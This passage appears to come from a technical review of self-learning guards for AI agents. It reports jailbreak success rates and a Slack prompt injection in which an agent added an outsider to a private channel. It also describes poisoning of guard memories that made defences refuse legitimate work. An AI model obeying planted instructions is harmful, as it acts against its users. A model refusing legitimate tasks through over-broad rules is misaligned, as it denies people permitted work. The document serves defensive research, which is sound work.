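Le and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment. They built memories from harmful tasks, froze them, and ran the agent on benign tasks with and without the rules. On AgentHarm, 14 rules learned from 11 harmful runs reduced benign utility from 66.9% to 64.7% and raised the false refusal rate from 0% to 5.1%. On WildJailbreak, where the harmless prompts resemble jailbreaks, 40 rules raised refusals from 6 to 10 out of 250, an increase that could be due to chance. Both tests used near-miss tasks and found only small losses.

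When SED continued learning during the AgentHarm benign tasks, utility fell further, to 63.1%. Freezing a memory after a period of learning may therefore protect legitimate work, but it would leave the agent without rules for newer attacks.

### How Membrane pairs attacks with allowed requests

Membrane is a separate guard that checks each request before the agent receives it. In its tests, the attacker is the user, so the tests don't cover instructions planted in emails or web pages.

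Each entry in Membrane's memory, called a cell, contains conditions for blocking a request and conditions for allowing a similar one. Membrane files cells under eight attack strategies, such as persuasion, role-play and encoding, plus a category for anything else. One cell can therefore apply to requests about unrelated subjects that use the same strategy.

Membrane learns from a harmful request and a benign counterpart together. Based on how the guard handled the pair, a planning model chooses whether to create, revise or delete a cell, or leave the memory unchanged. Another model writes the cell, and ordinary code rejects duplicates and incorrectly formatted entries. Membrane can therefore repair its memory after the guard wrongly refuses a request, while SED has no direct way to learn from such refusals.

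For a new request, Membrane searches for similar cells and uses a model to discard irrelevant ones. The guard then bases its decision on the remaining cells.

In one of the paper's examples, the guard allowed a request from a user who posed as a researcher to ask where traffickers sell ivory without being caught. The benign counterpart of that request asked where visitors could legally photograph elephants. The new cell covered requests that use a research framing to get practical details about illegal activity, but its exception was almost a copy of the photography request. That exception is overfit and would be little help to a real conservation researcher who wanted to know how customs officers detect smuggled ivory.

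### Six attack methods and 320 pairs

Choi and colleagues built a memory from 80 pairs of HarmBench requests, froze it, and tested it on 320 other pairs. For AgentHarm, they used 32 pairs to build the memory and 176 to test it. They applied six jailbreak methods to the harmful requests.

| Attack | What it does | HarmBench ASR | HarmBench benign refusals | AgentHarm ASR | AgentHarm benign refusals |
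|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Revises a prompt after each reply | 16.0% | 4.1% | 44.3% | 7.4% |
| PAP | Adds persuasive arguments | 22.3% | 6.1% | 53.2% | 14.0% |
| TAP | Explores several revisions and keeps the best | 8.2% | 4.9% | 26.3% | 8.9% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites the request and hides it in a routine task | 0.3% | 4.1% | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| FlipAttack | Reverses characters or words | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.9% | 12.3% |
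| AutoDAN-Turbo | Combines strategies from a growing library | 20.5% | 2.9% | 42.8% | 8.0% |

On AgentHarm, Membrane refused 7% to 14% of benign tasks, while the earlier guards refused about 28% to 85%. But it admitted more than 40% of harmful tasks under three of the attacks. Choi and colleagues scored the actions the model described, not tool calls it carried out, so the test doesn't measure completed agent work.

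The low refusal rate depended heavily on the model. With Qwen3-32B instead of the smaller Qwen3-8B, Membrane stopped more AgentHarm attacks but refused 35% to 48% of benign tasks. The unguarded Qwen3-32B refused none of them, so the guard caused the increase. A team that changes the model behind a memory therefore needs to rerun the benign-task regression tests, even if the stored rules stay the same.

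### What the benign half contributes

Another ablation gives the clearest evidence for pairing. Each row below adds to the row above, and the results are averages over seven settings, including harmful requests without a jailbreak.

| Memory | HarmBench ASR | HarmBench benign refusals | AgentHarm ASR | AgentHarm benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 4.3% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Past requests and the guard's decisions | 42.4% | 1.9% | 30.3% | 12.7% |
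| Cells describing attacks | 15.5% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Blocking and allowing conditions | 13.7% | 12.2% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| Benign counterparts | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 13.2% |

Cells that described only attacks stopped many more attacks but also refused far more legitimate requests. Giving each cell a place for exceptions made little difference until the model writing the cells also had a benign example. With that example, refusals of legitimate requests fell by more than half on both benchmarks, while the attack success rate hardly changed.

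The benign examples used for learning and testing came from the same source, which favours Membrane. A language model wrote the benign counterparts to HarmBench, and most were easy cases. Three of the researchers rated how harmful 100 of them looked, and the average was 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Membrane also reduced refusals of harmless prompts on harder tests from other benchmarks. On XSTest, the guard refused 16.0% of harmless prompts without a memory and 9.1% with one, while blocking about the same share of harmful requests. On the hard part of OR-Bench, its refusals of harmless prompts fell from 56.9% to 33.5%. The improvement is substantial, but refusing a third of harmless requests in a difficult category could still frustrate many users.

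How a defence stores its examples also matters. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same kinds of pairs instead of storing them as cells, then tested it on attack methods missing from its training. The trained guard averaged an F1 of 88.9%, close to the 90.9% Membrane reached after learning from those attacks as they arrived. But the trained guard refused 94.1% of the harmless prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench, so showing a model benign examples does not guarantee that it will learn when to allow similar requests.

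### Attacks missing from the memory

To test transfer, Choi and colleagues built memories from one attack method and tested them on the others. The average F1 was 80.8% on HarmBench and 69.5% on AgentHarm. These scores were 87% and 88%, respectively, of those reached when they tested memories on the same method they had built them from.

These retention figures include the guard's performance without memory. In the ablation, the guard alone had an F1 of 60.5% on HarmBench and 71.5% on AgentHarm. Transfer therefore preserved roughly 63% of the memory's added benefit on HarmBench, and may have given little or no benefit on AgentHarm. This comparison is rough because the ablation also included requests without a jailbreak. A no-memory score for the same attack combinations would give a clearer answer.

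In another experiment, the researchers withheld each of the six attack methods in turn. They built a small memory from the other five, then sent Membrane a stream containing only the withheld method. Membrane decided on each request before learning from it. The "before" figures come from a memory that never learned from the stream, and the "after" figures come from the last part of the stream with learning switched on.

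| Withheld attack | HarmBench ASR before | After | AgentHarm ASR before | After | AgentHarm benign refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.2% | 16.4% | 42.0% | 23.2% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| PAP | 46.6% | 27.0% | 73.9% | 34.5% | 5.1% | 17.0% |
| TAP | 15.9% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 14.3% | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| ReNeLLM | 13.4% | 3.2% | 31.2% | 1.8% | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| FlipAttack | 15.0% | 0.7% | 33.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 17.6% |
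| AutoDAN-Turbo | 32.8% | 20.7% | 53.4% | 39.9% | 4.5% | 9.4% |

The figures before learning come closest to a test on new techniques, and they vary widely. Persuasion attacks succeeded most often, while PAIR succeeded little more often on HarmBench than when the memory already covered it. But the memory still included TAP when PAIR was missing, and both methods work by refining a prompt, so a memory can still cover an attack's technique when the named tool is withheld.

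Learning during the stream reduced ASR on all 12 streams and increased benign refusals on 11 of them. The "after" figures exclude the period when Membrane was still adapting, so they understate how many attacks an operator would suffer before protection improved. The attacks came from a prepared collection and did not adapt to Membrane's new cells.

Choi and colleagues tested how much Membrane depended on having the correct labels. They normally used a separate reviewing model that could not see the benchmark labels. Replacing its verdicts with the correct labels changed the final F1 by at most 1.6 points per attack on HarmBench. The same comparison for SED would show how much it depends on its ground-truth checker.

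### The cost of a matched example

In the live streams, the benchmark supplied a benign counterpart for each attack, which a real attacker would not do. Choi and colleagues leave generating these counterparts during use to future work.

Someone therefore has to find or write a request that resembles the attack closely enough to be useful, and confirm that it is harmless. In the invoice case, a user's request to send an invoice to the company's accountant would work. Past legitimate runs could provide such requests, but a company might have no records of new or rare kinds of work.

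One example also covers only one reason to allow an action. A rule might allow sending invoices to accountants but still block sending contracts to customers. Using several counterparts for each attack would help but take more work.

Teams may not need a pair for every attack they see, provided the first few pairs cover the strategies that matter. On HarmBench, the first seven pairs produced about 20 of the 32.6 points of F1 gained from 80 pairs. On AgentHarm, eight pairs produced 7.3 of the 10.7 points gained from 32. Later examples often refined existing cells instead of adding new ones.

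### When someone corrupts the memory

A guard that learns from feedback can also learn from false feedback. Choi and colleagues tested whether mislabelled examples would make Membrane treat harmless requests as unsafe. When they added poisoned examples at a rate of 20%, refusals of benign requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. When they instead presented harmful requests as safe, the attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%.

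An attacker with direct access to the memory could do more damage. Planting cells at the same rate raised benign refusals to 32.1%, while ASR stayed at or below 2.5%. Choi and colleagues then gave cells of unverified origin one-tenth of the normal weight in searches. Membrane no longer retrieved the planted cells, and refusals returned to 10.8%. This fix would not stop false feedback that enters through the normal learning process, because the resulting cells receive full weight.

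## When one attack teaches a rule that blocks legitimate work

The poisoning tests on Membrane used false labels or direct access to its memory, but an attacker may need neither. In a preprint dated November 2026, Noor and Jiang let a single prompt injection succeed against an agent protected by SED. SED correctly classified the run as harmful and learned from it. After that, the injection no longer worked, but the agent also refused most legitimate requests for the same kind of action. Noor and Jiang call this an availability attack because it blocks users' work rather than weakening the defence.

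### How the rule became too broad

The experiment used AgentDojo's simulation of Slack, a workplace chat service with public and private channels. While working on a user's task, the agent read content containing a planted instruction and added an outsider to a private channel, which the user had not asked it to do.

The agent should have learned not to change a channel's membership at the request of untrusted content. The model that writes SED's rules sometimes left out that condition and treated membership changes themselves as unsafe. Rule B in the invoice example has the same fault.

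SED made this mistake with only some of its rules. In ten repetitions of a later experiment, it proposed 25 rules, of which 15 already had a condition on where the request came from. The other ten were too broad, an average of one per repetition. That was apparently enough to block legitimate work, because a sound rule does not cancel a broad one when the agent receives both.

A similar weakness had already appeared outside security. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn by reflecting on their own work, and found that experiences that were correct in their original context could lead to harmful generalisations elsewhere.

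Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways of corrupting SED:

- They tried to carry the attacker's instruction into a stored rule, but the rule writer summarised the attack instead of copying it.
- They flooded the memory to keep SED from retrieving a useful rule, but that rule still ranked highly in searches.
- They added related rules, hoping SED would merge them into an unsafe one. SED kept or strengthened the existing protection.
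- They planted false reports of harm in tool results, and the judge believed none of ten.
- They split a harmful result across harmless-looking steps, and the judge recognised the harm in all three cases.

Ten false reports and three split attacks are too few to rule out either method. Using the calculation for clean replay results, their true success rates could be as high as 26% and 63%. Still, the failures suggest that the weak point was generalizing from a correctly judged attack to a rule.

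### From 50 completed tasks to 18

The protected agent ran on a Nemotron model, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was SED's judge and rule writer. Noor and Jiang chose five legitimate tasks that involved adding or inviting people, and four unrelated Slack tasks. In a single run without memory, the agent completed all nine. It also obeyed the injection in all six tasks used to deliver it.

The main control was an agent with a clean SED memory, which had learned from one ordinary injection but not from the membership attack. Comparing it with the poisoned memory separates the effect of the new lesson from the effect of having any learned rules. Noor and Jiang froze the memories before testing and repeated each condition ten times.

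| Measure | Clean memory | After one membership attack |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Repetitions with at least one such task refused | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

The injection failed in all 60 attempts against the poisoned memory.

The five tasks in each repetition share a memory, so the 50 membership trials are not independent. Comparing repetitions instead avoids this problem. Fisher's exact test on 10 of 10 repetitions against 0 of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.00001, so the membership attack almost certainly caused the refusals. The share of tasks that an attack like this would block is much less certain.

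More membership attacks did not broaden the rule further. When SED kept running on benign tasks, the success rate recovered to roughly 60–65%. However, SED never deleted the rule, which still affected requests to add several people at once.

### Why two common tests would have passed the rule

A team that replayed the attack would have seen an attack success rate of zero. Testing variants of the attack would probably not have exposed the fault either, because an agent that distrusts every membership change will also refuse one requested in another language or from another document.

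The replay result is also weak evidence about the new rule. SED had already learned from an ordinary injection before the membership attack, and that earlier lesson may have provided some of the protection. To find out, testers would have to replay the attack with only the membership rule in memory.

The rule would also have passed a general benign suite, as it passed the four unrelated tasks. Even a suite that included the five membership tasks might have hidden the damage. Suppose that, without the rule, an agent completes all 97 tasks in a suite the size of AgentDojo's, and five of them involve membership. If the rule lowered the success rate on those five to 36%, the agent would fail about three of them. The overall loss would be about 3.3%, within a limit of 5%. Three losses and no gains also give a p-value of 0.25 on McNemar's test, so a team that looked only at the total could easily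 dismiss the losses as chance.

Near-miss tasks revealed the fault because Noor and Jiang scored them separately. On those five tasks, the loss was 64%.

### A check before the rule enters memory

Noor and Jiang then built a broadness check, which examines each proposed rule before SED stores it. The check has four steps:

1. **Generate legitimate requests.** A model writes eight requests for the same class of action as the attack. In this experiment, they covered adding one person, adding several at once, and inviting people from inside or outside the organisation. The model works from the proposed rule and the attack, and never sees the evaluation tasks.
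2. **Test the rule's scope.** A mechanical test flags any rule that restricts actions such as adding, inviting or granting access without a condition on who made the request or where it came from. A model also judges whether the rule would reject the eight requests. A rule counts as too broad if it fails either test.
3. **Narrow the rule.** SED's rule writer adds an exception for requests that come from the user, while trying to keep the protection against the original attack. The check then tests the new version, and allows at most two rounds of narrowing.
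4. **Accept the rule.** SED stores the narrowed version if it still detects the original attack and is no longer too broad.

If two rounds of narrowing do not produce a version that passes the scope test, SED stores the narrowest one that still detects the attack, and the check logs the case. A rule that fails the scope test can therefore still enter memory, although the preprint's introduction describes over-broad rules as "narrowed or rejected". In the experiment, the check successfully narrowed nine of the ten broad rules and let one through. A company that could tolerate a short gap in protection might prefer to hold such a rule for human review.

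The acceptance step uses the original attack but no held-out variants. This is a serious omission because narrowing a rule can make it overfit. If a rule makes an exception for requests from the user, an attack can exploit it by posing as the user, as did the three variants that got past Rule C in the invoice example. A narrowed rule could detect the original injection and miss all such attacks. Noor and Jiang found that the injection still failed in all 60 attempts after narrowing, but they did not test reworded or disguised versions. Replaying a held-out set before accepting each rule would measure how much the exception weakens security.

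The check also fits the capability it was tested on. Its mechanical test looks for restrictions on adding people and granting access, and the requests it generates cover the same kinds of actions as the evaluation tasks. A team whose agent handles invoices would need equivalent tests for payments and outgoing mail, and the Slack results don't show how well those tests would work.

### Comparing the check with a matched example

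The other remedy is based on Choi and colleagues' idea of pairing each attack with a similar request that the agent should allow. Noor and Jiang gave SED's rule writer one such request along with the record of the attack.

The two remedies were compared in a separate batch of runs, in which the agent with a poisoned memory and no remedy completed 52% of the membership tasks instead of 36%. Both remedies change how SED writes its rules, so each needs newly written memories and should be compared with unremedied memories from the same batch. The models' outputs varied between runs even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove most of the randomness.

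The 95% intervals for the two baselines run from 24% to 50% and from 38% to 65%. Noor and Jiang treat the batches as consistent because these intervals overlap. Overlap alone doesn't establish that, but directly comparing 18 of 50 successes with 26 of 50 gives a p-value of about 0.1, assuming independent trials. Shared memories make the real uncertainty larger, so the difference could well be chance. A pilot with three repetitions produced a success rate of 26.7%.

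| Memory | Nemotron, membership tasks completed | Nemotron, repetitions below the clean score | gpt-oss-120b, membership tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 10 of 10 | 44% |
| With a matched benign example | 82% | 7 of 10 | 72% |
| With the broadness check | 88% | 5 of 10 | 60% |
| Clean | 100% | 0 of 10 | 100% |

Both remedies clearly helped on Nemotron. The agent completed only three more of the 50 runs with the check than with the matched example, and that lead comes entirely from requests to add several people at once. It completed that task in 8 of 10 runs with the check and 3 of 10 with the matched example. On the other four tasks, it did slightly better with the matched example, completing 38 of 40 runs compared with 36.

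This pattern makes sense because a single benign example shows the rule writer only one kind of legitimate request. But the difference between 8 of 10 repetitions and 3 of 10 has a p-value of about 0.07, so the advantage needs confirming. A fairer comparison would give the rule writer several matched examples, including a bulk addition.

On gpt-oss-120b, the matched example did better than the check, but these figures are harder to interpret. Noor and Jiang say they counted only the two tasks that this agent completed reliably with a clean memory, because it failed some of the others through lack of ability. Ten repetitions of two tasks would give 20 trials, but neither 44% nor 72% of 20 is a whole number. Ten repetitions of all five tasks would fit the percentages. If the figures cover all five, some of the failures may be unrelated to the rules. Noor and Jiang don't give the number of trials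 in the preprint, and they treat the results on this model as a qualitative replication.

Neither remedy brought either agent back to its clean score. Even when the stored rule correctly exempted requests from the user, the agent sometimes read the exception and still refused a legitimate action that closely resembled the attack. Noor and Jiang suggest that this might also explain the check's weaker result on gpt-oss-120b, since a precise rule only helps if the agent applies its distinctions, but they did not test this.

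The broadness check cannot catch this failure because it assesses the rule without running the agent. Running the protected agent on the eight generated requests, with the new rule in its instructions, would test both the rule and how the agent applies it. This would take extra computing time only when SED writes a rule.

### Agents that ignored the injection

SED learns nothing from an injection that the agent ignores, so Noor and Jiang tested which models would follow the planted instructions without a defence. They used the Slack attack and another that added a payee in a banking task. In 16 trials per model, Nemotron followed the instructions 15 times, gpt-oss-120b 13 times, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never did.

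The paper also lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as resistant, but with less evidence. The model resisted all 16 attempts in a different banking test, but its entries in the main comparison are blank, with a note that the trials still need to be run.

These models may still be vulnerable to this kind of poisoning. No successes in 16 independent trials would be compatible with a success rate of up to 17%, and an attacker needs only one success to teach SED the rule. Resistance also varies with the attack and the setting. When Le and colleagues tested an undefended Kimi K3 agent on DTap, planted instructions succeeded 26% to 41% of the time, depending on the domain.

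Noor and Jiang studied one defence and mainly one capability, and always used the same model as judge and rule writer. A different rule writer might include the missing condition more often. The same attack would be worth running against HARD, which also deploys new rules without trying them on benign tasks.

### Rules learned from false alarms

SED can also learn an over-broad rule when nobody has attacked it. In controlled tests with only benign work, its judge sometimes labelled legitimate actions harmful because they were sensitive, such as adding a colleague to a channel, summarising a restricted channel for an authorised user, or updating a field in a record. SED then treats the run as an attack and can write a rule against it. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning.

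They did not measure how often it happens, but Le and colleagues had already seen it on AgentHarm.

Even a low false-alarm rate could matter, because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 legitimate runs and falls for ten attacks, and the judge catches every attack but wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate runs. SED would then learn from ten attacks and 50 false alarms, so five-sixths of its lessons would come from legitimate runs.

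The broadness check may not help much with these rules. In its last step, the narrowed rule must still detect the run that the judge flagged. If that run was legitimate, the check preserves a restriction on legitimate work. Adding an exception for user requests might limit the damage, but the rule would then probably stop detecting the flagged run, so the check would reject that version and keep a broader one. Noor and Jiang report no test of the check on false alarms.

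A second judge or a person could review flagged runs before SED learns from them. In the invented case, that means 60 reviews for 10,010 runs, which is manageable.

### Allergy attacks on worm signatures

Security researchers described a similar problem twenty years earlier in defences against worms, which are programs that copy themselves across a network. Worms can spread too fast for people to write signatures by hand, so researchers built signature generators that collected suspicious traffic, extracted what it had in common and sent the resulting signature to a filter at the edge of the network.

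*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker could make an automatic signature generator block a network's normal traffic. Chung and Mok tested Autograph, which treats a computer as suspicious after it makes many failed connection attempts, then looks for content that recurs in its later traffic. In an allergy attack, the attacker's computers make enough failed attempts to be treated as suspicious, then send pieces of ordinary web requests. Autograph turns those pieces into signatures, and the filter that uses them blocks real users who make the same requests.

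To avoid false alarms, Autograph kept a list of harmless content that it must never use as a signature. Chung and Mok made their attack harder by filling this list with the requests for their three target web pages and five related ones. The attack still produced at least one harmful signature in at least eight of ten rounds, at every setting where the pieces were long enough to form one. Because the pieces started at different points in a request, Autograph divided them into blocks that did not match those on the list. Many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer.

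The experiment used recorded attack traffic without the background traffic of a live network. Background traffic could have made the attack harder, but Chung and Mok argued that an attacker could compensate by using more computers and sending more copies.

Comparing each new signature with a large collection of normal traffic would help, but Chung and Mok pointed out in 2006 that an attacker could target traffic that did not exist yet. News sites often put the date in their web addresses, so a signature that matches next week's date will match nothing in today's collection. In *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, Chung and Mok (2007) presented two attacks that such a collection could not stop. Through analysis and experiments with two other generators, Polygraph and Hamsa, they found that the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to the CNN, Amazon and Google websites.

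A benign suite built from an agent's past work has the same gap. If a company has never used its agent to add new employees to chat channels, a rule against membership changes will block no task in the suite, and the fault will appear when the company starts using the agent for that job. Generated requests like those in the broadness check can cover some work the agent hasn't done yet, and rerunning the suite after each change in the agent's duties can catch more of these faults.

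Allergy attacks differ from the attack on SED in that Autograph mistook harmless content for part of a worm, whereas SED's judge was right that the membership attack was harmful. But correct labels are not enough to protect a learner. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) attacked Polygraph using only correctly labeled samples, and found that an attacker who controlled their content could prevent or severely delay the learning of an accurate signature.

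Chung and Mok traced the weakness to generators that ignored how the content in a signature helped the worm succeed. They contrasted these with Vigilante, which replays an attack, records how it takes control of a program, and works out which conditions the input had to meet. Normal traffic does not meet those conditions, so they judged that Vigilante should resist allergy attacks. They based this on analysis and did not test it by attacking Vigilante. In the Slack case, the comparable condition is that the request to add the outsider came from retrieved content, not from the user.
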